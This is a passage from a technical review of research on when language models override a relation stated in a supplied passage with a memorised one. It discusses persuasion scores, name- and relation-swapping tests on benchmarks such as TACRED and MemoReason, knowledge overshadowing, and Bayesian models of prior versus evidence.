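The sum runs over every possible answer a. If the passage changes nothing, each fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the score. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over many passages:

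χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) ψ(c, q),

where p(c) is the weight of each passage. Strictly, p(a | q) is the average of the model's answer probabilities over all the passages that might precede the question. The closed-book probabilities are a convenient substitute when testing a single pair, although the average can then come out higher.

Suppose a model without a passage gives "owner" a probability of 0.70 and "founder" 0.30. Three passages might have these effects, with scores in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

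| Passage | Owner | Founder | Persuasion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly states the founding | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Mentions the founding in passing | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| States the ownership | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

If the three passages have equal weight, the susceptibility score is about 0.35. "Owner" is still the most likely answer after the second passage, so the memorisation ratio would usually count that passage as having no effect, but the persuasion score shows a small one. The third passage agrees with the model's memory, so the ratio doesn't apply to it.

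The scores don't measure whether an answer is right, so they can't replace the sorted counts. A passage about the founding would also have a positive persuasion score if it made the model more certain of "owner".

Du and colleagues used the scores to test whether context changes a model's answers less when the entity is familiar. For each of 122 relations, they compared 50 real entities with 50 invented ones, using open questions such as "What is the capital of Slovenia?" and yes–no questions. They tested six Pythia models, an older family whose training text is public. In the model with 6.9 billion weights, answers about real entities were significantly less susceptible to context for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions and 61 with yes–no questions. The smallest model showed no such difference, perhaps because it had memorised too little.

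Among real entities, susceptibility was lower when the entity and its answer appeared near each other more often in the training text. The correlation was −0.23, so this frequency explains only a small part of the differences in susceptibility. Most of these tests asked the model to name or confirm an entity, but a smaller test asked about the relationship between two people or characters. In that test, susceptibility was lower for pairs known as enemies than for pairs known as friends.

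Popularity may also matter less for some facts than for others. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes a later measure based on the persuasion score. Models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute, and whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than popularity did. For mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film, however, Jeripity Venkata found that popularity predicted resistance but the number of edits to the subject's entry in the knowledge graph Wikidata did not.

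### Generated answers or probabilities

The ratio normally uses the text that a model generates, whereas the persuasion score needs probabilities. A tester can also use probabilities to choose between two candidate relations. For each candidate, the tester adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The candidate with the higher total counts as the answer. This avoids having to sort free text and shows how close the choice was.

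But comparing only two candidates cannot distinguish an override from a misreading. If the model would have written "employee", the comparison still records either "founder" or "owner". Fouilhé and colleagues scored their models both by comparing two candidates and by checking the answers the models generated. The two methods agreed closely on how often models gave the memorised answer (correlation about 0.98) but less well on how often they followed the passage (about 0.73), mainly because the models sometimes generated a third answer.

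Probabilities also depend on how the tester words each candidate:

- A longer phrase usually has a lower total, because each extra token lowers it. Dividing by the number of tokens can help, but Zhou and colleagues found that this worked best for Llama 2 while the plain total worked best for GPT-3.5.
- A relation with several common wordings, such as "owner", "owns" and "proprietor", has its probability split between them.
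- Du and colleagues saved computing time by looking only at the next token, which can't distinguish candidates that begin alike. "Co-founder" and "co-owner" could have this problem.

Testing is harder still for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of "owner" immediately after the question may differ from its probability after several paragraphs of reasoning, and only the later probability determines what the user sees. Testers also can't get the probabilities they need from many commercial models.

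Generated answers are therefore the better basis for the main count. If the tester collects many for each passage, the share of each answer also gives a rough estimate of its probability, even for answers that are not on the list.

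## Testing by changing the names, the sentence or the relation

To get the closed-book answer, a tester removes the passage and keeps the names. A tester can also keep the sentence and replace the names in it, or keep the names and replace the relation that the sentence states. A model that reads the passage should respond to each change differently from a model that answers from memory:

| Change | Model that reads the passage | Model that answers from memory |
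|---|---|---|
| Sentence removed, names kept | has no basis for an answer | gives the same relation as before |
| Names replaced, sentence kept | gives the same relation as before | may give a different relation |
| Relation replaced, names kept | gives the new relation | gives the same relation as before |

Changing the relation works best for entity pairs with several true relations, because the new relation can also be true. But most published experiments change the names or the sentence, and several of them ask the model for an entity instead of a relation.

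### Changing or removing the sentence

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. They gave it a sentence, the name of one entity and a few words that stood for the relation, and BERT had to supply the other entity. They then replaced the correct entity in each sentence with a random one, for example changing the actor Ryo Kase's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 56.4%, while the accuracy of an older system built for relation extraction stayed about the same (58.0% and 58.8%).

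The researchers concluded that much of BERT's accuracy on the original sentences came from facts it had already learned. They are probably right, but the accuracy scores don't show how many of the new errors were memorised answers such as "Yokohama". The edited sentence also still called Kase a Japanese actor, which is a reason to doubt "Yorkshire".

In their 2022 study, Wang and colleagues trained models of other researchers' design on benchmarks such as TACRED. They then hid the sentence, left only the two names, and had the models name a relation. For three common relations (job title, employer and origin), one model gave the same answer as it had with the sentence in more than half of the cases. In more than 80%, its original answer was among its top two guesses from the names. The names in TACRED often point to the correct relation, so these results don't show that the model ignored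 the sentence.

Wang and colleagues therefore built a harder test set from the items whose names suggest the wrong relation. LUKE, one of the models, had an F1 score of 51.9 on these items and 58.8 on all of TACRED. On a relabelled version of TACRED, it scored 65.3 on such items and 80.2 overall. The names misled LUKE on some items. But a model that used only the names would have scored close to zero on this set, so LUKE must have used the sentences to get most of its correct answers.

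In some errors, the names seem to have overridden the sentence. One sentence describes a prisoner, Alan Gross, passing the days in a Cuban military hospital. The correct relation between Gross and Cuba was country of residence, but the model answered "origin", the same answer it gave when shown only the names.

The researchers' remedy subtracts the scores a model gives when it sees only the names from its scores for the full sentence. It raised LUKE from 51.9 to 69.3 on the harder set, but only from 58.8 to 61.7 on all of TACRED. The gain on the harder set is larger partly because the names in every item there suggest a wrong relation, so lowering that relation's score can hardly do harm.

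### Changing the names

If Michelangelo replaces Leonardo da Vinci in "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa", the sentence becomes false but still states that one entity created the other. Nolano, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials*, made such replacements in 6,277 sentences from TACRED. They replaced the first entity, the second or both, in four different ways, and tested six models built for relation extraction, one of them in two versions. On the original benchmark the average F1 was 68.0. After the replacements it was:

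| Replacement | Example with both replaced | First entity | Second entity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity from another sentence with the same relation | Michelangelo painted *The Scream* | 53.8 | 50.1 | 48.1 |
| Entity of the same type, from a sentence with another relation | Barack Obama painted *Balloon Girl* | 50.5 | 45.6 | 39.2 |
| Entity of a different type | Stratolaunch painted the Berlin Wall | 40.1 | 22.9 | 16.0 |
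| Name hidden | (blank) painted (blank) | 33.5 | 20.6 | 14.5 |

Across all twelve versions, Nolano and colleagues report an average F1 of 35.0, a fall of 48.5%. That average combines very different tests. Half of the versions hide a name or produce implausible sentences, such as one in which an aerospace company paints a wall. With the mildest replacements, F1 averaged about 51, a fall of roughly a quarter.

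Even a quarter may be too high, for two reasons. The score of 68.0 is for the standard test set, but names could be replaced only in sentences where both entities had Wikidata entries, so the two scores may cover different sentences. A new name can also change the correct answer. If a city replaces the country in "He lives in Italy", TACRED's label should change from country of residence to city of residence, but the test still uses the old label.

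The models' wrong answers also differ from overrides, in which a model gives a relation it associates with the two names. After a replacement, the models most often answered "no_relation", which is by far the most common label in TACRED's training data but has no special connection with the new pair of names.

To test for that, the tester could instead insert a pair for which the model has a strong prior, such as Brad Pitt and *Moneyball*, into a sentence that clearly states a different relation, such as "X criticised Y". If the model answers "starred in", it has given the relation it associates with the names. The same sentence with two unknown names shows whether the model can recognise criticism at all.

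Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?*, replaced the whole test set. They trained two models to find biographical relations, such as place of birth, in one collection of sentences and tested them on another. One collection, NYT, contains newspaper sentences that a computer labelled by distant supervision. The other, TACRED-RE, is a version of TACRED in which professional annotators corrected difficult items. The results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, on an F1 scale from 0 to 1, were:

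| Training data | Tested on NYT | Tested on TACRED-RE |
|---|---|---|
| NYT | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| TACRED-RE | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The drops are large, but the two collections differ in their names, wording and labelling rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much the names contributed. Its findings about the labels are more useful. NYT contains a sentence labelled with Enrique Krause's nationality, although the text doesn't clearly state it. A model can learn to give that label only by using outside knowledge or by guessing from the names. The flaw in distant supervision described earlier affects testing as well as training, because the guess is scored as correct on a test set with such labels.

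Arzt and colleagues also criticise benchmarks that allow only one relation per item. In one TACRED-RE sentence, a woman "was born and reared in Baltimore", and the label is city of birth. "Reared" implies that she also lived there, so a model that answers "city of residence" is marked wrong even though the sentence supports its answer.

### Whole documents with fictitious names

*MemoReason*, the September 2026 benchmark mentioned earlier, replaces names more carefully than any previous test. Its researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program. They turned each one into a template by marking its names, numbers and dates, and wrote 12 questions for each, or 1,200 in total. They then filled each template with invented details ten times, which produced 12,000 fictitious versions of the questions.

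The invented details follow rules that keep the text coherent. If a document reports fourteen casualties, nine of them injured and five dead, the new numbers also have to add up. A person's age has to stay plausible, and events have to stay in order. An AI model drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people checked them, changing almost half of the question–answer pairs. The researchers searched Wikipedia and the web to make sure the invented names weren't real.

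Some of the questions ask for a fact that the document states, while others require arithmetic, reasoning about dates or another inference. They don't ask for a relation between two entities. The correct answer changes with the invented details for some questions and stays the same for others. Some questions can't be answered from the document, and the model should decline to answer them.

All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents. On reasoning questions whose answers changed, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The largest fall for any single type of question, 15.7 points, was for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on inference questions, and the uncertainty is wide (6.5 to 24.8 points). Over all the questions, the falls were smaller:

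| Model | Real names | Fictitious names | Difference (points) | Wrong answers that match the real-world fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 3.4 | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 1.3 | 1.1% |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 5.3 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.4 | 3.2% |

A small drop in accuracy can be a large relative increase in errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, but its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%.

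More reasoning didn't remove the difference. GPT-OSS 20B lost 3.1 points at its lowest reasoning setting and about 4.4 points at the two higher ones, but the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish these losses.

Questions whose answer the document states outright are the closest to relation extraction. When the answers to these questions changed, accuracy fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points, and the drop was statistically significant for six of the nine models. The previous section's control with invented names can therefore be harder for a model even when the passage states the answer.

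To test whether the models recognised a document despite its new names and recited the real answer, the researchers counted how often a wrong answer on a fictitious document matched the correct answer for the original. The last column of the table gives this share for reasoning questions whose answers changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 325 wrong answers to these questions, and about six or seven matched the original answer. For questions whose answer the document stated, the share was never above 1.0%.

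These low rates rule out one specific problem, in which a model identifies a famous article from its structure alone and repeats what it has memorised about it. They don't show that overrides are rare, because changing the names removes the associations that could cause them. Suppose a document about Tom Hanks and Playtone now describes "Orlen Vask" and "Brimfold". A model that associates Hanks with owning Playtone has no such association for the new names, so they wouldn't lead it to answer "owner". The rates don't show what the model would do if the passage kept the name Hanks and stated a less familiar relation.

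Another experiment in *MemoReason* comes closer to that situation by replacing only some of the details, so that real names appear next to invented facts. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards one half, then partly recovered as the documents became fully fictitious. *MemoReason* attributes the drop to conflicts between the text and what the models had learned about the remaining real entities. The drop may also occur because half-altered documents are odd, with real people doing invented things in invented places. Counting how many of the extra errors matched real-world facts would help to decide between the two explanations.

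The questions without an answer in the document correspond to passages that state no relation. On these questions, most models showed no clear change when the names were changed, and the few significant differences went in both directions. The results therefore don't settle whether models guess more often when the names are real, as they might because they have something to guess from.

Some researchers replace names to correct the error as well as to test for it. *Improving LLM’s Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks* (2025), for instance, found that models kept closer to the supplied facts when the names were anonymized.

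### Changing the relation

Okonkwo and Arpinar (2026), in *Do LLMs actually use relations in a KG?*, kept the names and changed the relation. They presented the work at SIGDIAL's *Main Conference* (2026) in August. Six models had to continue a conversation in one to three sentences, using a triple from a knowledge graph. Each model received the triple in three forms:

- with the correct relation, such as (*Iron Man*, starred_actor, Robert Downey Jr.)
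- with a wrong relation, such as "written_by"
- as the two names without any relation.

The conversations came from two datasets. OpenDialKG supplied 3,216 turns, mainly about films, books, sports and music. WoW-KG, which the researchers built from Wikidata, supplied another 778.

To measure how much a reply changed, Okonkwo and Arpinar used ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. It is 1 for identical texts. They subtracted it from 1, so that 0 means no change, and then compared the effect of a wrong relation with the effect of none:

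ratio = change after a wrong relation / change after removing the relation.

| Model | OpenDialKG | WoW-KG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.827 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.978 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.915 | 0.932 |

The ratios ranged from 0.82 to 0.98, so giving a wrong relation changed the replies almost as much as giving none. Okonkwo and Arpinar infer that the models mostly relied on the names and that the correct relation added almost nothing.

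This inference doesn't hold, because a model that uses the relation correctly could have the same ratio. Given "written_by", it would write about Downey as a screenwriter. Given only the names, it might write about the film's success. Both replies would differ greatly from the original one about Downey's role. Okonkwo and Arpinar expected a ratio near 0 from a model that uses the relation, but the ratio can be near 0 only if a wrong relation has almost no effect, as one would expect from a model that ignores the relation.

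The ratio also hides how large the changes were. Two invented models illustrate the problem:

| Model | Change after a wrong relation | Change after removing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the relation | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Ignores the relation but varies its wording | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

To separate these cases, a tester can run the prompt with the correct relation twice. If the two replies differ by 0.38 on average, the same difference after a wrong relation is ordinary variation. In this experiment, removing the relation also changed the prompt's format from a triple with an arrow to a plain list of two names, and that alone may have changed some replies.

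The share of replies that stay identical when the relation changes would be more informative than the ratio, because random variation in wording can't explain an identical reply. When the triple gave the genre of the novel *Blood Promise* as young-adult fiction, the model described it as a young adult fantasy novel in the *Vampire Academy* series. It gave the same reply, word for word, with the wrong relation, "starred_actors".

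But even in this example, the model might have disregarded the relation because it was obviously a mistake, since a genre can't star in a novel. It might still use relations that make sense. A stricter test would use a wrong relation that is possible for the two entities, such as Downey writing *Iron Man*. When a pair has several true relations, the test could replace one with another. If the triple changed from "founder" to "owner" and the model still replied that Hanks founded Playtone, it would be hard to defend the reply as a sensible correction.

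In other cases, the relation clearly did affect the reply. The actor Robert Duvall wrote, directed and starred in *The Apostle*, but when the triple connected him and the film by "sport played", the model mentioned baseball-related roles. Okonkwo and Arpinar count this as a failure because the model followed the wording of the label and not its formal meaning in the knowledge graph. The reply is poor, but the mention of baseball shows that the model didn't ignore the relation.

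Three raters also compared GPT-4o's replies for 100 OpenDialKG turns, without knowing which triple each reply came from. They preferred the reply based on the correct relation in 53% of cases and the one based on the wrong relation in 8%. In 58% of cases they couldn't tell which reply came from the wrong relation, but in the rest they could, so GPT-4o didn't always disregard the relation. When the two replies were identical, the share they couldn't tell apart rose to 95%, which adds little because the raters could only guess.

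Okonkwo and Arpinar suggest that familiar names reduce the relation's influence on the reply. Their evidence is a correlation between familiarity and how much the reply changed, which was −0.108 on OpenDialKG and −0.071 on WoW-KG. Replies about familiar entities changed slightly less, which fits this explanation. But judging by the squared correlations, familiarity accounts for only roughly 1% of the variation on OpenDialKG and 0.5% on WoW-KG. With thousands of turns, even such a weak association is statistically significant.

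They also argue that larger models rely more on memory, because the larger model in each family usually had a higher ratio. The exception was Qwen2.5 on WoW-KG, where the smaller model's ratio was slightly higher. But a model can get a high ratio by following the relation as well as by ignoring it, so these figures are weak evidence that larger models rely more on memory.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about overrides because the model was asked to continue a conversation naturally, not to state how the two entities were connected. A reply that mentions Downey's performance after a triple about writing may be unhelpful, but it isn't a wrong answer to a question about the triple.

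### When the answer depends on the relation

Models do much better when they must use the relation to answer. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Qin, Cohen and Reddy tested 11 open models with about 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights. Each prompt stated two relations among three entities and asked about a third relation that followed from them. For example, if Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, then Alice is Carol's grandmother. The 14 versions of the task also covered comparisons, such as who is older, and networks in which one thing promotes or inhibits another. The prompts contained no worked examples, and the researchers didn't train the models for the task.

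Models with more than about 10 billion weights reliably inferred the missing relation in most versions. They did equally well when random three-letter strings replaced the names. The models couldn't have memorized family relations between such strings, so they had to use the relations in the prompt.

Qin and colleagues also changed a name inside the network. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read about one family, Alice, Beth and Carol, and about a second family, Daisy, Eve and Fiona. They then replaced the activity at the first mention of Beth with the activity at Eve's name. The model now answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, and no longer as if she were Daisy's daughter. This suggests that the models represent who an entity is separately from how it is connected to others.

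These results make it unlikely that a large model answers "owner" for Playtone because it can't represent a relation stated in a short text. They come from an experiment in which the names were uninformative and the answer depended on the relation. The models in Okonkwo and Arpinar's experiment may still have sometimes ignored the relation, because the names there were often familiar and a model could write a good reply without it. Neither experiment included a direct question about a stated relation when the model's memory strongly favoured another.

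A tester can create that situation by changing the relation and the names in the same experiment. Each real pair appears in two passages, one stating the rarer relation and one the frequent relation, and both passages appear again with invented names. The earlier measure D, the rate of errors towards the frequent relation minus the rate of errors in the opposite direction, then has two values:

effect of the real names = D for real names − D for invented names.

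In the earlier example with 200 pairs, the model made 30 errors towards the frequent relation and 8 in the opposite direction, so D was 0.11. Suppose that with invented names it makes 12 and 7, so D is 0.025. The effect of the real names is then 0.085, or 17 errors in 200 passages. Because D subtracts errors in one direction from errors in the other, it largely cancels the extra difficulty of unfamiliar names, as long as that difficulty doesn't favour either relation. The remaining 0.025 reflects the model's general tendency to prefer one relation over the other for entities of that kind.

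## How frequency in the training data becomes a preference

A model that associates Brad Pitt with starring in *Moneyball* has to weigh that preference against a passage stating that he produced the film. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows when the preference wins. For two relations r₁ and r₂, it is:

p(r₁ | c, q) / p(r₂ | c, q) = [p(r₁ | q) / p(r₂ | q)] × [p(c | r₁, q) / p(c | r₂, q)].

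The left side is the odds of r₁ against r₂ after the model has read the passage. The right side multiplies the prior odds by how much better the passage fits r₁ than r₂.

Suppose the prior favours "starring" over "producer" by 20 to 1 and there are no other options. The result then depends on how strongly the passage favours "producer":

| Passage favours "producer" by | Odds of "starring" to "producer" | Probability of "starring" |
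|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 20 to 15 | 57% |
| 100 to 1 | 20 to 100 | 17% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 20 to 10,000 | 0.2% |

A model that always gives its most likely answer would be wrong only in the first case, but one that samples answers according to their probabilities would also be wrong in the second case about one time in six.

A tester can use the formula in reverse to find how much weight a passage had, even if the network doesn't perform this calculation. In the earlier example of persuasion scores, a clear passage moved "owner" from 0.70 to 0.10 and "founder" from 0.30 to 0.90, so it multiplied the odds of "founder" against "owner" by 21. The passage that mentioned the founding only in passing multiplied those odds by less than 2.

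### Why a clear passage might not be enough

The sentence "Pitt produced *Moneyball*" seems to belong in the last row of the table, because people almost never write it to say that he acted in the film. If the user also asks for the relation "in the given context", the prior should hardly matter.

For an ideal reader, that is correct. A prior helps when a passage is vague. If a text mentions only Pitt's work on *Moneyball*, "starring" is a sensible guess. But when the passage is clear, a strong prior can't cause an override by itself. The model must also handle the passage or the question badly, which could happen in several ways:

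- **It gives the passage too little weight.** If evidence of 10,000 to 1 counts as only 10 to 1, "starring" keeps a probability of 67%.
- **It partly answers a different question.** If a tenth of the model's answer depends on which relation holds in the world, "starring" gets a probability of almost 10%, however clear the passage is.
- **It loses the word that matters.** If "produced" has no influence on the answer, only the names are left, and "starring" is back at 95%.

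### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* for cases where one part of a prompt suppresses another. For example, a model asked for female researchers in deep learning may name Yoshua Bengio, who is a man, because "deep learning" outweighs "female". If A is the dominant part of the prompt, B is the suppressed part and y is the answer, then p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A).

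*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for a law that predicts how often this happens. It divides each training statement into shared tokens, distinguishing tokens and an answer. In "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day", "Happy" is shared, "New" and "Groundhog" are the distinguishing tokens, and "Year" and "Day" are the answers. If "Happy New Year" is much more common in training, the model may continue "Happy Groundhog" with "Year".

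Their measure is the relative hallucination rate:

R = HR / RR.

HR is the probability of the frequent answer after the rare prompt, and RR is its probability after the frequent prompt, where it is correct. If a model gives "Year" 45% of the time after "Happy Groundhog" and 90% of the time after "Happy New", R is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. An R of 1 means changing the distinguishing word doesn't change how often the model gives the frequent answer.

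The law relates R to P, the number of frequent statements divided by the number of rare ones:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c).

The constant α sets how steeply R rises, and P_c is the ratio at which R reaches zero. Each doubling of P adds the same amount to R. The law can hold only over a limited range, because R would eventually exceed 1.

To test it, the researchers trained models from scratch on statements made of random tokens, so that the models had no earlier knowledge to draw on. They varied the ratio from 2:1 to 5:1, 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 and 100:1 and held the other conditions constant. R rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the ratio. A law fitted to these models also predicted the rates of models fine-tuned (given further training) on invented facts in ordinary language, with an average error of 8.0% of the actual rate.

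The 2024 paper gives figures for individual models. These are the relative hallucination rates of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights after fine-tuning:

| Task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When an event happened | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Where an event happened | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| A person's gender | 57.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| Questions with "not" | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
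| Random tokens | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

The law fits the second row well, since a line through the row's first and last figures predicts values close to those measured in between (60.4% at 25:1 and 67.4% at 50:1). But the line also predicts 28% at 1:1, where neither answer is more frequent. If the line holds at that ratio, part of R comes from ordinary confusion between similar prompts. Also measuring errors in the opposite direction, as D does, would remove that part.

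### Length and model size

The same law applies to length, which Zhang and colleagues define as

L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) / distinguishing tokens.

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing token is "singer", and L, the total number of tokens, is 7. In the experiments, R also rose with the logarithm of L. This may mean that a single word stating a relation, such as "produced", affects the model's output less in a long paragraph than in a short sentence.

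The 2025 paper illustrates this with GPT-4o. When asked about a dead cat put in Schrödinger's box, the model said the chance of finding it alive was 0%. When the prompt surrounded the word "dead" with a longer description of the box, the model answered 50%, as in the famous thought experiment about a live cat. This is only one example, but it resembles the case where a passage states a relation, because the prompt contained the word that determined the correct answer.

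The evidence for an effect of model size is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that R rises with the logarithm of the number of weights, and they suggest that larger models compress rare knowledge into common patterns. In the 2024 results for random tokens, however, Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion weights had almost the same average rates (77.3% to 78.7%). The rate was higher for the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights (82.1%) and for larger models from other families (about 89% to 91%), but those families also differ from Pythia in ways other than size.

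Overshadowing also depends on training time. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained four Pythia models from scratch at ratios of 5, 25 and 100 and measured overshadowing after every pass through the data. It often rose to nearly 100% early in training and then fell to 0%. Larger models peaked sooner and recovered faster.

Their explanation is that frequent statements cause most of the error at first, so training concentrates on them. Once the model has learned them, rare statements cause more of the remaining error, and training shifts to those. If so, R depends on how far training has progressed, and a single measurement could show larger models doing either better or worse.

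Surprisingly, higher ratios also led to faster recovery. This may be because the experiment fixed the total amount of data, so a ratio of 100 left about one-seventeenth as many rare statements to learn as a ratio of 5. With more data, recovery was slower. Huang and colleagues suggest that large commercial models never fully recover because their training text is so big and varied, but they didn't test this.

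### A check against real training text

Zhang and colleagues also looked for overshadowing in OLMo and its training text, Dolma. They asked the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for lists of people, such as outstanding male nurses or Black scientists, and counted how often the requested group and its more common counterpart appeared in Dolma. Female nurses appeared 112,177 times and male nurses 5,124 times, and OLMo's list of male nurses included a woman.

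The direction of the errors fits the theory, but the check covers only five requests, all of which produced errors. The paper gives no error rate and no comparison with groups that Dolma mentions equally often. For a question about who was *not* a physicist known for relativity, the ratio was only 1.6 to 1, and models may get questions containing "not" wrong for reasons other than frequency.

### From training examples to passages

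The law can't directly predict overrides, because the experiments tested what models had memorised and the law has no term for evidence in a passage. A model has to remember that "Day" follows "Happy Groundhog", since those words don't reveal it. But when a passage names a film's producer, a model can use that answer even if it has never read the fact before.

One of the fine-tuning tasks comes closer, because the prompt contained the answer. It told the model to end the proverb "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts" instead of "words". But the models had trained on examples of that instruction, whereas a user's passage is usually new.

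The ratio P may still help estimate the prior odds, though the figures for Llama 2 suggest that the odds could be lower than P. If Dolma contains 20 statements that Pitt starred in *Moneyball* for each statement that he produced it, the prior odds could be less than 20 to 1. On questions about where an event happened, a tenfold rise in the ratio took R from 51.2% to 74.4%. Treated as probabilities, these rates correspond to odds of 1.05 and 2.9, an increase of only 2.8 times.

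Zhang and colleagues also propose a method that strengthens the suppressed part of the prompt while the model generates an answer. The method doesn't depend on the law being exact.

### A bias towards common relations

The closest evidence on relations themselves comes from an experiment that did supply the text at run time. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models a premise and asked whether it implied a second sentence, the hypothesis. Both sentences named the same two entities, so the answer depended on the relations. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies "George Bush is a politician from Texas".

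The researchers then replaced the relation in each premise with a random one that suited the same kinds of entity, producing premises such as "George Bush resided in Texas". The hypothesis usually no longer followed, so a model that accepted it was usually wrong. When the researchers checked the new premises by hand, 9.6% still implied the hypothesis.

They suspected two biases. A model might accept a hypothesis because it had memorised the hypothesis as a fact, or because the hypothesis used a more common relation than the premise did. To measure memory, they showed each model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. To measure how common a relation was, they looked up its wording, without the names, in Google's counts of phrases in books. They left out items whose two relations were about equally common, which made up a third of the total.

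To separate the biases, they replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X" and "food Y". This almost eliminated memorised facts. GPT-3.5 still judged only two of the hypotheses to be true, and the shares for LLaMA and PaLM were 6.2% and 3.9%. The table shows how many times likelier each model was to accept a hypothesis wrongly when the bias favoured it:

| Model | Hypothesis has the more common relation (names hidden) | Model has memorised the hypothesis (real names) |
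|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| PaLM-540B | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The preference for common relations therefore doesn't require knowledge of the particular entities. The effect was smaller with real names, perhaps because the models relied on memorised facts when they could.

Memory also did more harm than relation frequency on the original items, where some hypotheses did follow from their premises. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when memory favored the right answer and 10.8 when it favored the wrong one. The gap was smaller for relation frequency, with scores of 53.5 and 43.2. In a smaller check, GPT-4 also did worse on items where either bias favored the wrong answer.

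McKenna and colleagues found that telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true hardly helped. It still wrongly accepted 39.0% of memorised hypotheses and 17.6% of others, compared with 41.3% and 18.8% without the instruction. All of these models are now old, so the effects may differ in size in current ones.

The preference for common relations also has a reasonable source. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often implies a general one. For example, someone who sprints also runs. A model may therefore have learned that replacing a rare word with a common one usually keeps a statement true. That rule would help it judge what follows from a sentence, but might influence it less when it has to name the relation itself.

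The most frequent relation overall may not be the most frequent one for a given pair of entities. "Visited" may be more common than "founded" in books as a whole, but in text about Bill Gates and Microsoft, the founding comes up far more often than any visit.

### A framework built on corpus counts

In July 2026, researchers proposed a mathematical account of how such counts could lead to wrong answers. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a model's inference as a path with two parts. A key is a noticeable feature of the prompt, such as a name or phrase. It brings up a task, which can be an association to retrieve or a rule to apply. Each path has a prior based on counts in the training text:

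π(k, t) = π(k) × π(t | k).

Here π(k) is key k's share of all key occurrences, and π(t | k) is the share of k's task occurrences that belong to task t. A shortcut is a path that has a higher prior than the correct path but leads to the wrong answer.

In one example, a model must decide whether a description fits Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, and is told that the person did *not* formulate special relativity. Training text connects special relativity with Einstein so often that the model may choose him despite the "not".

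Their main theorem compares the shortcut's answer y_s with the correct answer y* for a prompt z:

P(y_s | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(y_s | z; k_s, t_s) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)] ≳ 1.

The final ratio compares how reliably each path leads to its own answer, and the theorem assumes that this ratio is at least 1. Under that assumption, the shortcut's answer is at least about as probable as the correct one.

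The theorem omits a term that Bayes' rule includes, which is how well the prompt fits each path. It assumes that the prompt doesn't change the odds between the two keys or the two tasks. With prior odds of 20 to 1 in favor of "starring", that relation would keep a probability of at least 95% however clearly the passage said "produced". The theorem therefore assumes the failure that an account of overrides must explain.

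Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification and give a more general version. Suppose the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of any path by at most B. Then

odds of the shortcut path ≥ prior odds / B².

If B is 10, the evidence can count against the shortcut by at most 100 to 1, so prior odds of 20 to 1 in its favor can't fall below 0.2. Those odds equal the 17% probability in the earlier table, which is now a minimum. The shortcut is certain to win only if its prior odds exceed B². The theory doesn't determine how large B is for a real model and a clear passage, which is the crucial question.

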